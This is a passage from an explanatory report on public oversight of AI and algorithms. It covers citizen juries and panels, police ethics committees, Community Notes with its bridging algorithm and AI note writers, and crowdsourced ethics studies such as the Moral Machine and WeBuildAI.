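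People also have to be willing to take part and keep coming. Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026), in *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, describe a jury that considered how an AI system should ration electricity in Brussels during a shortage. The organisers recruited 100 potential jurors online and in the street, then chose 20 by lot within quotas. The jurors were paid and met for three eight-hour days at weekends. Only 14 people came to the first session, 12 to the second and nine to the last. Some jurors said they had joined because they were already interested in AI or civic life.

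Nine people can still have a useful discussion, but they can't reliably represent a city. If nine people are chosen at random, there is a 39% chance that none of them will come from a group that makes up a tenth of the population, and those who stay to the end are not a random selection. Organisers can recruit substitutes or pay participants more, but they can't do much about people who have no interest in attending.

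The Brussels system was hypothetical, with no data, model or planned launch, so nobody could answer the jurors' detailed questions about how it would work. The jurors wrote stories about possible futures and decided which households should have priority. One exercise, choosing between two fictional types of household, started as a game but became a difficult argument about vulnerability and fairness. The jurors produced seven principles, including that the system should meet everyone's basic needs, favour disadvantaged people, and never cut anyone off before someone had verified their situation.

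That last principle is a request for a human in the loop, which engineers could build into a system. Most of the others are much vaguer. Pop Stefanija and Heyman had hoped that a jury would improve on experts' abstract lists of principles, but they acknowledge that it produced a rather similar list. With a working prototype, the jury might have been able to say which data the system should exclude or how long a household could safely go without power.

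### Who sets the question

The Brussels organisers also told the facilitators to discourage jurors from discussing whether to use AI at all, because the project that paid for the jury was about AI. One juror complained afterwards about the lack of debate on whether AI was necessary or desirable. The jury therefore shows only which conditions nine people in Brussels might attach to such a system if someone had already decided to build it, and isn't evidence that people there would accept it.

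Petit and Oleart (2026), in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, make the stronger accusation that two panels they observed were examples of "citizenwashing", which means involving citizens so that a policy appears to have public support, without seriously considering what they say. In 2023 the European Commission brought together 150 people from across the EU to discuss "virtual worlds", online environments such as the metaverse. In 2024 the Belgian government, which then held the presidency of the Council of the EU, gathered 60 Belgians to discuss AI. Each panel met three times over about two months.

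According to Petit and Oleart, the organisers influenced the results. The Commission asked what should guide the development of "desirable and fair virtual worlds", assuming that Europe should develop them. Most of the expert input came from Commission staff, followed by academics, then companies and IT consultants. The organisers showed a promotional film from the carmaker Renault with no critical view to balance it. An improvised theatre group gave comic answers to participants' questions alongside the experts' real ones. In the last session, one participant was still asking what the metaverse was.

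The panel made 23 recommendations. More than a quarter concerned research, innovation and jobs, while only one mentioned binding legislation and only one mentioned penalties for companies. A few months later, the Commission published its strategy on virtual worlds, in which it acknowledged the panel but cited the recommendations mainly where they supported its own arguments.

The Belgian organisers invited more than 40 experts, but Petit and Oleart found no critics from trade unions or data rights groups among them. When participants seemed too negative about AI, the organisers changed the selection of experts for the final session to "re-balance" the discussion. A moderator cut off a participant who asked why the session on defence had ignored Israel's use of AI. The panel produced nine broad statements, which an official promised to pass on to politicians. EU negotiators had agreed on the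 AI Act two months before the panel first met.

Defenders of the panels can reasonably reply that participants may simply have wanted Europe to invest in technology, and that agreement with official policy doesn't prove manipulation. Petit and Oleart accept that point, and also that organisers must narrow a subject to make it manageable. They say they are criticising this kind of panel, not public deliberation in general. Their evidence is mainly their own observations, notes and interviews, supported by a count of the experts and an analysis of the recommendations. No other panel heard different experts on the same question, so nobody can say how much the choice of experts affected the recommendations.

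That comparison is feasible. The British organisers ran two juries with the same witnesses to see whether they would reach the same conclusions. The Commission could run two juries, with industry choosing the witnesses for one and its critics choosing them for the other, and measure how much the recommendations differed. A large difference would support the claim that the choice of witnesses largely determines the result.

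Some of the criticism holds without such a test. Changing the experts because participants are too critical is bad practice, whatever its effect. The organisers also had a commercial interest. Missions Publiques, a consultancy that helped run both panels, had lobbied the Commission to hold one on technology. The British juries were better protected against such influence, because independent overseers checked the material, their organisers published it, and researchers who had not designed the juries analysed the discussions. The Commission could have added similar safeguards at little cost.

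### What officials do with the recommendations

Van der Veer and colleagues report that the British juries informed the ICO's guidance on how organisations should explain AI decisions, which it wrote with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Two of the paper's authors worked for the ICO, so they were well placed to know. Under the guidance, organisations should consider the context and the effect on the people concerned. This fits the jurors' distinction between a stroke and a job application, but the regulator might have written much the same guidance without the juries.

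The campaign group Connected by Data brought together people from across England for the People's Panel on AI, held over a week in autumn 2023, around the time of the British government's AI Safety Summit. They questioned experts, attended public events and discussed their own experiences. *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023) lists a global governing body for AI as the first recommendation, which no British department could carry out alone. The panel had a more modest effect on a university project about public attitudes to AI. The University of Sheffield's *Improving AI is reliant on evidence that includes people's experiences and opinions* credits the panel's advice for the decision to publish the findings as an online comic.

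A powerful sponsor doesn't guarantee results either. In 2019 France convened 150 people chosen by lot to propose ways of cutting greenhouse gas emissions. Over seven meetings, they drafted 149 proposals with help from lawyers and technical experts. The president had promised, "without a filter", to put the proposals to a referendum or parliament, or to carry them out directly. Most never took effect in their original form, and a 2021 law weakened several of the main ones (Ter-Minassian 2025, *Democratizing AI Governance*).

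A government may have good reasons to reject a panel's advice. Voters can remove a minister but not a panel member, and a panel may not have considered the budget or the effect on other policies. But if officials don't respond to each recommendation and explain their rejections, nobody can tell whether they considered the advice or ignored it. A sponsor could also promise in advance to respond by a certain date, as Meta does with its Oversight Board.

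### The West Midlands police committee

A citizen panel usually disbands before anyone builds the system it discussed. A standing board can ask to see the design, request changes and then check whether the developers made them.

West Midlands Police, one of England's largest forces, has a data lab that builds tools to forecast crime and assess offenders. In 2019 the force and the region's elected Police and Crime Commissioner set up an ethics committee to advise on the lab's projects. According to the commissioner, the committee's role includes keeping people's rights central to the lab's work. Its members include local lay people, academics in law, computer science and philosophy, and representatives of the police and the commissioner.

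The committee normally meets every three months. The lab sends a briefing paper and presents the project, often with the officer who would be responsible for using it. After discussion, the committee can advise the force to approve the project, approve it with minor or major changes, or reject it. It can also ask for more information or, if a policy is already in use, advise whether to continue it. The lab considers the advice and may return with a revised version. The committee has no budget or legal powers, and the chief constable makes the final decision.

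Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing*, studied whether this advice makes a difference by reading the committee's minutes and interviewing 26 people: ten committee members, six people from the police and its lab, and ten community representatives. Marion Oswald has chaired the committee since it began, so the study is not independent, though it does include criticism of the committee. Its most useful evidence is about specific projects, and readers can partly check that evidence against the minutes.

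In the clearest case, a national police data project built a model to predict who would commit serious violence with a gun or knife in the next two years. An interviewee from the police side recalled telling the committee that the model's predictions were 54% accurate. The committee repeatedly objected that this was too low. Developers later found a coding error, and the true figure was much lower. The project ended, partly because of the committee's objections. If 54% of the people the model flagged had gone on to commit such an offence, 46 of every 100 people the police visited would not have done so, and the true figure would make that number higher.

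The committee also questioned the data in a tool that helps officers decide which offenders to focus on. Police stop some groups far more often than others, so records of stops can make members of those groups look riskier even when the searches find nothing. The lab removed records of searches that had found nothing, and one police interviewee said this did not make the model less accurate. The lab also tested whether the remaining data could be used to infer a person's ethnicity, and reported that they could not.

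A third dispute about this tool was unresolved in mid-2024. The lab wanted to add data on people whom the police had named as suspects but not charged, because this might produce better estimates of harm. Some committee members worried that it would undermine the presumption of innocence and greatly increase the number of people the tool marked as high-risk. Even if the data improved the predictions, someone would still have to decide whether an unproven accusation should bring a person more police attention.

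### Influence without power

Interviewees disagreed about how much influence the committee had. One police representative couldn't think of a recommendation they had simply ignored. Another thought the committee had too much influence, because staff treated its approval as required and finished tools were waiting for it. One committee member said the lab's revisions did not always fix the problem, and another couldn't tell whether the committee's advice made a difference.

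Counting abandoned projects wouldn't show how much the committee influences the lab. In minutes published by the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner (2020), the committee praised the lab for dropping a flawed project and noted that no advice was needed. The lab had already decided to drop it, although the prospect of presenting it to a critical committee may have encouraged that decision. A project may also continue under the same name after the committee has persuaded the lab to remove its worst feature.

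Oswald and colleagues found no public document that systematically records whether the force followed the committee's advice on each project. To find out, residents and journalists would have to trace projects through years of minutes. A table listing each recommendation, the force's response and the final design would be easy to maintain and would also help the committee.

The committee depends on the police for information as well. Members complained more than once that the lab asked them to judge a model without explaining how officers would use it. A map of likely knife crime has different consequences if youth workers use it to plan visits than if officers use it to justify searching people without individual suspicion. Because the commissioner's office provides the committee's staff and the police provide its evidence, the committee could easily become too deferential to both. The violence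 model and the argument over suspect data suggest that it did not, at least in those cases.

The committee, since renamed the West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel, describes in its 2024/25 annual report a chatbot that answers calls to 101, the police non-emergency number. After members raised concerns, the force made the chatbot tell callers that they were not speaking to a person and let them bypass it to reach one. The panel also worried that a model for identifying dangerous stalkers would produce many false alarms and missed cases, and asked the lab to bring it back after more work. These are plausible improvements, but the panel is reporting on its own success and gives no figures on what happened to callers or victims.

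### A legal duty to consult

Oakland, California, has given its board a more formal role. The mayor and the city council appoint the nine members of its Privacy Advisory Commission. Under a 2018 city ordinance, a department that wants to buy or use surveillance technology must first submit an impact report and a proposed policy to the commission. The commission makes a recommendation, but the elected council decides whether to approve the request.

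Because departments have a duty to consult the commission, they can't lawfully avoid it by keeping quiet about a purchase, whereas the West Midlands committee relies on the force's cooperation. Residents can also sue if the city breaks the ordinance. The commission can force a public debate, but the council may still approve a system that the commission opposes, as long as the council has followed the procedure. A veto would give the commission more power, but it would also let appointed members overrule elected councillors.

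In either place, the board's workload limits what it can examine. The West Midlands committee had met 20 times by July 2024. A board that meets for four hours every three months and spends an hour on each project can review 16 projects a year. That may be enough for one police force's new tools, but not if suppliers change their software every few weeks. The board could concentrate on the riskiest systems and ask to see one again only when its data, purpose or error rate changes, though someone else would have to monitor the error rate.

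### Finding faults that developers missed

The public can also help find technical faults. In *How public involvement can improve the science of AI*, Matias and Price argue that people with direct experience of a system can make its evaluation more accurate as well as more democratic. One of their examples is Allegheny County's child welfare tool. Call screeners who used it often noticed when a fault had produced a bad score. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group and the American Civil Liberties Union reanalysed the tool and found a bias against Black families that the original evaluation had missed.

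The developers' evaluation had relied on AUC, which compares cases in pairs, as the test of the sepsis warning model did. Here AUC is the share of pairs in which the family that later had the predicted outcome got a higher risk score than the family that did not. This average can hide poor results for certain pairs. Suppose that in a tenth of all pairs, a white family had the outcome and a Black family did not. If a tool ranks only half of those pairs correctly but 90% of the rest, its overall score is still 86%. A developer who looked only at that figure would not see how often the tool gave Black families without the outcome higher risk scores than white families with it.

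Their other example involves complaints against Chicago police. The city filed each complaint under a single category, so the data showed only one kind of misconduct even when a complaint described several. When community members read and labelled the complaints, they found allegations of sexual violation that the official categories had hidden. Anyone who trained or tested a system on the official data would have missed those allegations too.

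The people in both examples had a reason to look, access to detailed records and, in the Allegheny case, statistical skill, so neither example shows that a randomly chosen jury would have found the fault. It makes sense to involve such people before a system's tests are designed, when they can suggest which groups to compare and which outcomes the data leave out.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, has long done something similar. It began to involve patients in 1988, after campaigns by people with AIDS, and a patient representative first served on one of its advisory committees in 1993. It now has more than 200 patient representatives, who advise on matters such as which side effects are tolerable and which results a drug trial should measure. The FDA trains them, checks for conflicts of interest, and pays their travel costs and lost wages.

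Lenhart (2026), in *The Federal Government Should Pilot a Decision Subject Representative Program*, proposes that US agencies buying AI systems take advice from people subject to their decisions, as the FDA does from patients. A job seeker who has been through automated screening could advise on a hiring tool, or a parent on school software. Lenhart reports that FDA staff found patients asked questions nobody else would have raised. But patients have complained that they can't tell whether they affected decisions, and conflict-of-interest rules make it hard for them to work with both the FDA and drug companies. Lenhart therefore wants any pilot to include an evaluation of the representatives' influence.

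### Four levels of evidence

A panel or board may follow a fair and well-informed process, change its participants' views, lead officials to decide differently, and thereby reduce harm. It can succeed at one of these and fail at another. The table shows how far researchers have studied each in the main cases.

| Case | Quality of the process | Change in participants' views | Change in official decisions | Change in harm to the public |
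| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| British juries | Studied in detail | Votes recorded after the evidence, with no matching vote before it | Organisers report an influence on guidance | Not studied |
| Brussels jury | Studied by its organisers | Surveys before and after, but no change reported | None possible, as the system was hypothetical | Not studied |
| EU and Belgian panels | Studied by critical observers | Not measured | Policy compared with the recommendations | Not studied |
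| West Midlands committee | Studied by a team that included its chair | Interviews only | Interviews, minutes and project papers | Not studied |

The quality of the process is easiest to study because researchers can watch it. Organisers can measure changes of view by asking participants the same questions before and after they hear the evidence, and preferably also asking a similar group that hears none. Researchers could measure an effect on decisions by asking officials to write down what they intend to do before they receive the advice, then comparing that plan with the final decision. This would be much better evidence than asking officials years later whether they had listened.

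Harm is the hardest to measure, partly because advice can both cause and prevent it. When the West Midlands force shelved the violence model, it probably spared some harmless people a visit from the police. It might also have lost a few warnings about people who went on to attack someone. Researchers could have estimated both by running the model without showing officers its predictions, then checking which of the flagged people committed serious violence. If the committee also recorded why it objected, researchers could see whether it had been right to worry, and whether it rejected better tools for the same reasons.

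## Crowds that check individual items

A board that meets every three months can examine a tool, but it can't check the millions of posts or decisions that the tool processes. Some online platforms ask thousands of volunteers to check items one at a time. The volunteers don't need to be experts, because under the right conditions the majority vote of mediocre judges is more accurate than any one of them.

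### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet proved the basic result in 1785. Suppose a question has one right answer and one wrong one, and each member of a group has the same chance *p* of choosing the right one. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent, so one person's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely. If *p* is above 50%, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows.

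Take 11 people who are each right 60% of the time. The majority is right if at least six of them are. The chance that exactly *k* of them are right is

C(11, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(11 − *k*)

where C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from 11. Adding up the results for *k* = 6 to *k* = 11 gives 75%. With 101 such people, the majority is right 98% of the time. But if each person is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 11 is right 25% of the time, and a bigger crowd does even worse.

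Independence is the harder condition to meet. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that people who vote in secret and never speak to each other may still make the same mistakes because they have seen the same evidence. Suppose one item in five comes with a convincingly edited video, and each person has only a 20% chance of judging it correctly. On the other items each person has a 70% chance, so each is right 60% of the time overall. A majority of 11 people is right 74% of the time, almost the same as if their errors were independent. But a majority of 1,001 people is right only 80% of the time, because each video fools most of them at once, whereas with independent errors the majority would almost never be wrong.

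Organised voting does more damage. If three of the 11 people always vote for the wrong answer, at least six of the other eight have to be right for the majority to be right. If each of those eight is right 60% of the time, the chance of that is 32%. Once organised voters make up more than one-sixth of the crowd, honest voters with the same 60% accuracy will usually lose, and a larger crowd doesn't help if the organised share stays the same.

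### Early experiments on news

Around 2020, several research teams tested whether lay people could judge the accuracy of news. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) summarises their conflicting results. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) found that ratings from small, politically balanced groups of paid online workers predicted whether most professional fact-checkers would call a headline true. Resnick and colleagues (2021) found that a large enough panel of informed lay people could outperform three journalists. But Godel and colleagues (2021) found that informed lay people did worse than professional fact-checkers, even with help from algorithms.

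Balancing a group politically makes it less likely that most members share the same partisan error, but a platform that relies on volunteers has less control over who votes on what. One early study of Twitter's volunteers found that they tended to rate posts and notes from the opposing political side rather than their own.

### How a note reaches the public

Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter, is the best-known working system of this kind. It started in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch. Suppose a post shows envelopes in a bin and claims that election workers threw away ballots this week. A volunteer, whom X calls a contributor, writes a short note with a link to a source, explaining that the photo is several years old and the envelopes were empty.

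At first, only other contributors see the note. They rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. An algorithm then labels the note "helpful", "not helpful" or "needs more ratings". In practice, a note needs about ten ratings to earn the "helpful" label. If it earns that label, everyone sees it directly below the post, which stays up.

A simple majority vote would let the larger political camp decide which notes appear. The algorithm therefore looks for notes that appeal to people who usually disagree, an approach called *bridging*. Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, describe the model behind it. It predicts the rating that rater *u* will give note *n*, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful:

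predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

- *μ* is the general mean, which reflects how readily raters as a whole call notes helpful.
- *i*ᵤ is the rater term, which is higher for people who like most notes.
- *i*ₙ is the note term, which becomes the note's score.
- *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive if the two are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides.

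The algorithm has no data on raters' politics. It searches for the values that best reproduce the actual ratings, so it assigns similar viewpoints to people who rate alike. In practice, these viewpoints closely follow the left-right divide, according to Li and Bakker (2026) in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*.

Suppose the general mean is 0.3 and every rater term is zero. Left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1 and right-leaning raters have a viewpoint of +1. Ten people rate each of two notes:

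| | Partisan note | Bridging note |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left-leaning raters who found it helpful | 8 of 8 | 4 of 5 |
| Right-leaning raters who found it helpful | 0 of 2 | 4 of 5 |
| Helpful ratings overall | 80% | 80% |
| Note's viewpoint, *f*ₙ | −0.5 | 0 |
| Note term, *i*ₙ | 0.2 | 0.5 |

For the partisan note, the model predicts 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for left-leaning raters and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for right-leaning ones, exactly matching their ratings. Viewpoint can't explain the bridging note's support, because any value that raised the prediction for one side would lower it for the other. The model can fit that support only by raising the note term. In the 2022 version, a note needed a score of at least 0.40 to appear, so X would display the bridging note and leave the partisan one undecided, even though both had the same share of helpful votes.

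The real algorithm also penalises large values, and the penalty on the note term is five times as heavy as the penalty on viewpoints. It therefore explains ratings by viewpoint as far as possible before raising a note's score. The penalty also holds down the scores of notes with few ratings.

Bridging weakens both threats to Condorcet's result. Errors that appeal to only one side, and campaigns by one side, will rarely get a note displayed. But a falsehood that both sides believe can still get through, and bridging makes it easier to block a note than to promote one. If all five right-leaning raters agreed to mark the bridging note unhelpful, its score would fall from 0.5 to 0.1. The Decoder's *Meta's own supervisory body warns that Community Notes are no match* cites research in which bad raters making up 5% to 20% of all raters could suppress helpful notes they targeted.

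To limit manipulation, the 2022 version ignored people whose early ratings matched a note's eventual label less than 66% of the time. Together with similar tests for writers, this removed about half of all raters. It presumably excluded some manipulators, but could also exclude people who were right when most others were wrong.

### Accuracy, reposts and delay

The algorithm measures agreement, so researchers have to test separately whether notes are accurate. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Allen and colleagues of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines, in which 97% of the notes examined were judged entirely accurate. That is impressive, but the study covers only one subject, and that subject has many authoritative sources to link to.

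Twitter also tested whether notes change what people believe. Wojcik and colleagues surveyed thousands of Twitter users, showing misleading posts with notes to a random selection of them and the posts alone to others. In April 2022, people who saw notes chosen by the bridging algorithm were about 26% less likely to agree with the post's claim, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. In an earlier survey, the reduction was 41% for notes chosen by bridging methods and 22% for notes chosen by a large majority vote. Twitter then randomly hid notes from some users of the live site. Users who could see the notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost the posts.

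More recent studies found larger effects. Slaughter and colleagues (2025) estimated that reposts fall by 46% after a note appears. Chuai and colleagues (2024) estimated that notes reduce the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average and roughly double the odds that the author deletes the post. X did not assign these notes at random, so these figures depend on how well the researchers estimated what would have happened without the notes.

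A note can't affect reposts made before it appeared. Suppose a post would get 1,000 reposts, 750 of them before the note goes up. Cutting the other 250 by 46% prevents 115 reposts, or 11.5% of the total. The Decoder cites two analyses that found average delays on X of 26 and 65.7 hours. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that notes written between September 2025 and March 2026 took a median of about six hours to receive a verdict. The system may have become faster, but a few very late notes can also raise an average far above the median.

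Most notes never appear. One study that The Decoder cites found that X displayed 8.3% of proposed notes, and another found that 87.7% of those proposed between January 2021 and January 2025 remained undecided. Notes can fail to appear for reasons other than poor quality. Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026, 54% of undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings, so they had little chance of appearing. The rest had enough ratings but not enough agreement.

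### AI writers and human raters

In September 2025, X began to let AI systems propose notes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had set out the design, in which people and AI both write notes but only people rate them. The crowd therefore oversees the AI, because an AI note is shown to the public only after enough people have approved it.

AI writers soon produced a large share of the notes. Columbia Journalism Review reported early on that eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of the notes visible each day. By June 2026, X's own AI writer alone wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed ones, according to Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes for X. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a mixed approach that X has also tried since February 2026, in which its Grok model drafts a note and contributors rate it and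 suggest changes.

Raters seem to like AI notes. R Street Institute examined 31,464 of them from the first seven months and found that 18.0% reached the public, compared with 8.9% of human notes. Among notes that received a verdict, raters found 88.8% of the AI notes helpful and 68.5% of the human ones. Part of the difference may come from the choice of posts. AI writers work from lists of posts where users have requested a note or questioned a claim, while people can write about any post, including those that hardly anyone will see.

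Li and Bakker made a fairer comparison by running their own AI writer on X between November 2025 and January 2026. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. X published 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human notes. However, X gave AI writers access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, so the AI notes usually came later and had a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes. Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all rated the AI notes higher on average, with the smallest gap among right-leaning raters. The AI notes still scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18, when Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post.

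These results measure whether raters approve of the notes, not whether the notes are accurate. X trained one of its writing models on what raters had found helpful, and uses another model to reject drafts that raters are unlikely to approve. This probably encourages neutral wording and good sources, which raters say they like in AI notes. But if raters tend to believe a certain kind of wrong note, the same training would encourage those notes too. One system that writes half of all displayed notes can also repeat a mistake across many posts. Professional fact-checkers could look for such errors by auditing a random sample of displayed AI notes.

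Renée DiResta, who has studied election rumours for several cycles, built an AI to write fact-checking notes for the 2026 US midterms. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* describes how reliable information about a new rumour can be hard for an AI to find, and how raters may not approve a correction even if it is accurate and neutral.

### Whether raters can keep up

AI can write notes far faster than volunteers can rate them. If AI systems could post without limit, raters would spread their time over more notes and fewer of them would reach ten ratings. X therefore limits how many notes each AI writer can post a day based on its *hit rate*, which is the number of its notes rated helpful minus the number rated unhelpful, divided by all its notes that count towards the limit. A hit rate of 10% generally allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500.

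X's own writer also discards most of its drafts. In four weeks of June 2026, it drafted notes for about 77,000 posts from its largest list but submitted notes for about 9,000 of them. It can also withdraw a note after as few as three ratings if they are poor. Miller and colleagues found that this writer produced 52% of displayed notes while using 22% of all ratings. R Street Institute's figures from earlier in the year show a similar difference, with 304 ratings per displayed AI note and 908 per displayed human note.

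So far, AI writers seem to make better use of raters' time than human writers. The saving comes from software that discards drafts it predicts raters would reject. Raters can still reject any note they see, but they never see the accurate drafts that the software wrongly discards. If nearly every AI note they see is good, they may also become worse at spotting a bad one, as radiologists did when cancer was rare. Nobody seems to have tested this by planting false notes.

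AI notes may also discourage human writers. Miller and colleagues say AI writing adds to human work, and report that the number of notes displayed each day rose by 86% in about a year. But if X's own AI writer produced 52% of the higher total, as it did in June, the number from everyone else must have fallen by about 11%. No human had proposed a note for 42% of the posts that displayed one in June. Miller and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people were satisfied with the AI note. Some may instead have given up because the AI usually proposed a note first, and those people could lose their skill at researching claims.

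### Meta's version

Meta ended its professional fact-checking programme in the United States in 2025 and adopted a similar system, based on X's open-source algorithm, for Facebook, Instagram and Threads. The Decoder reports that Meta published about 900 notes in the first six months, and that about 6% of proposed notes were published. Over the same period, Meta labelled about 35 million Facebook posts in the EU based on the work of professional fact-checkers. The gap is very large, although this comparison exaggerates it because one fact-check can lead to labels on many copies of a claim.

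By September 2026, Meta's Community Notes had more than 1.4 million contributors and over 50,000 notes, and Meta said that more than 200 million people in the US had seen a note in July. *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) points out that this is only 0.036 notes per contributor and that the totals are little evidence of effectiveness. They don't show what share of misleading posts received a note, how quickly it arrived or whether it changed anyone's mind. *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found notes on only 3% of the false Instagram posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. This is a rough measure of coverage because the website's choice of posts may be unusual, but a system that misses 97% of them is a poor replacement for fact-checkers.

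After the November 2026 midterms, Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks* that amateur fact-checkers behave differently from professionals. A Community Note on Meta's platforms does not affect how widely Meta distributes a post or whether its author earns money from it, whereas Meta could demote posts that its professional fact-checkers had rated false.

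Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking Latin American countries in September 2026. Its Oversight Board had warned in March against introducing them in some places, including repressive states and countries in armed conflict. The bridging model may also work badly where politics has more than one main divide. The algorithm uses whichever division best explains the ratings, which might be support for a popular footballer (Jahangir, 2026, *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout*). A note could then win approval from fans and non-fans while one ethnic or religious group rejected it. Meta could check for this by surveying each group about the notes it displays, much as Twitter did with Democrats and Republicans in 2022.

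## Asking large numbers of people to judge ethical questions

In crowdsourced ethical review, researchers or companies ask large numbers of people ethical questions, such as whether a self-driving car should protect its passengers or a pedestrian, and use the answers to set or test a system's rules. Nobody can check these answers against facts, as someone usually can when Community Notes raters judge whether a post is misleading. Most participants answer alone and online, without the discussion that a citizen panel provides.

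People's answers to ethical questions can be used to survey opinion, to help build a rule that makes decisions, or to judge how an existing system behaves. A survey only has to report what people think, but the other two uses also require a way to combine conflicting views. Condorcet's jury theorem doesn't help with that, because it assumes that one option is correct.

### The Moral Machine

The largest survey of this kind is the Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016. It showed visitors sets of 13 accidents in which a self-driving car could not save everyone, and asked whether the car should stay on course or swerve. In one example, staying on course kills three elderly people who are crossing against the signal, and swerving kills a man, a woman and a boy inside the car. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233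 countries and territories.

The website varied nine factors, including the victims' age, sex, fitness and social status, how many there were, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. Because it combined the factors at random, the researchers could estimate each one's effect separately. Young characters survived 49 percentage points more often than old ones, so users saved the younger group about three times in four. Users also strongly preferred to save people over pets and more lives over fewer. They had weaker preferences for women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people.

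The preference for the young was much weaker in a cluster of mostly Asian and Islamic countries, and stronger in a cluster that included Latin America. Users in countries with more economic inequality favoured high-status characters more.

Users chose to take part and were predominantly younger men, as Valley News reported, so their forty million answers do not come from a representative sample. But 492,921 users gave details about themselves, and the researchers compared them by age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. On every factor, both groups in each comparison leaned the same way, so a better balance of users would probably have changed the size of the preferences more than their direction. Even a better-balanced group of users would have left out people without internet access. Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the data as the final word.

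The format may have distorted the results more than the sample did. Users had to pick a group to kill and could not tell the car to ignore a characteristic. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, gave some British and American participants the same kind of forced choice, and 87.7% chose to save women over men. When other participants could also choose to treat men and women equally, 97.9% did. About 80% wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally.

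In their reply to Bigman and Gray, the Moral Machine researchers objected that the first two options mentioned killing, while "treat equally" did not. They also had data from 585,531 users who set a slider for each factor, with equal treatment at the midpoint. The most common setting for sex and fitness was equality, but most users favoured the young. On social status, users had favoured executives in the dilemmas but usually set the slider to equality. Each slider started at a position inferred from the user's earlier choices, which may have influenced the result. Both teams found that most people don't want cars to consider sex, but their results conflict on age, which matters more for policy because German guidelines from 2017 prohibit cars from distinguishing between people by age.

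Even a perfect survey wouldn't show whether the popular choice is right. If everyone on earth preferred to save executives over homeless people, that would show how common the prejudice is, but it wouldn't justify building that prejudice into a car. In *Why we need more than just data to create ethical driverless cars*, a response to the study, the philosophers Lazar and Klein (2018) argue that such data are not enough. Awad and colleagues don't claim that they are, but argue that a government should know what the public thinks even when it decides otherwise. If it refuses to give children priority, for example, it should expect anger when a car kills a child and have its explanation ready.

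### Models that vote on food deliveries

A project with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, turned people's judgements into working software, whereas the Moral Machine never controlled a car. When a shop has food that is about to expire, the charity's staff choose an organisation to receive it, such as a food pantry or shelter, and a volunteer drives it there. Staff often chose whatever was convenient, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. Sending more food to poorer areas might have meant longer drives for volunteers.

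Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, asked the people involved to settle this trade-off. They collected 23 sets of views: three from the charity's staff, eight from recipient organisations, six from volunteers and six from donors. Each participant saw 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients and chose which should get a donation. The recipients differed in travel time, local poverty, when they had last received food, and several other factors. Software then estimated how much weight each participant gave each factor. These weights form a personal model that can score any organisation.

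Participants could also write their own scoring rules. Of the 15 who completed this stage, ten preferred the model that the software had learned from their choices and five preferred the rules they had written. One participant chose the written rules because they believed policy should follow from principles rather than case-by-case reactions, even though the rules predicted only 76% of their later choices and the learned model predicted 90%. One staff member wrote rules that favoured poor areas, but gave more weight to travel time when comparing actual pairs. The way the researchers asked affected which values they found, as it did with the Moral Machine's dilemmas and sliders.

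For each donation, every model ranks all the eligible organisations. The software combines the rankings by the *Borda rule*. If there are *m* organisations, a model gives *m* − 1 points to its first choice, *m* − 2 to its second, and so on down to zero. The software then ranks the organisations by their total points. A member of staff sees the top 12 and makes the final choice.

Nearly all participants thought that influence should depend on a person's role, and the researchers averaged their suggestions to set the weight of each group's votes. The charity's staff got 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Each staff member's model counted about five times as much as each recipient organisation's.

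Lee and colleagues tested the result on 1,760 past donations:

| | Staff's actual choices | The combined models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inequality between organisations (0 = equal, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in the areas served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

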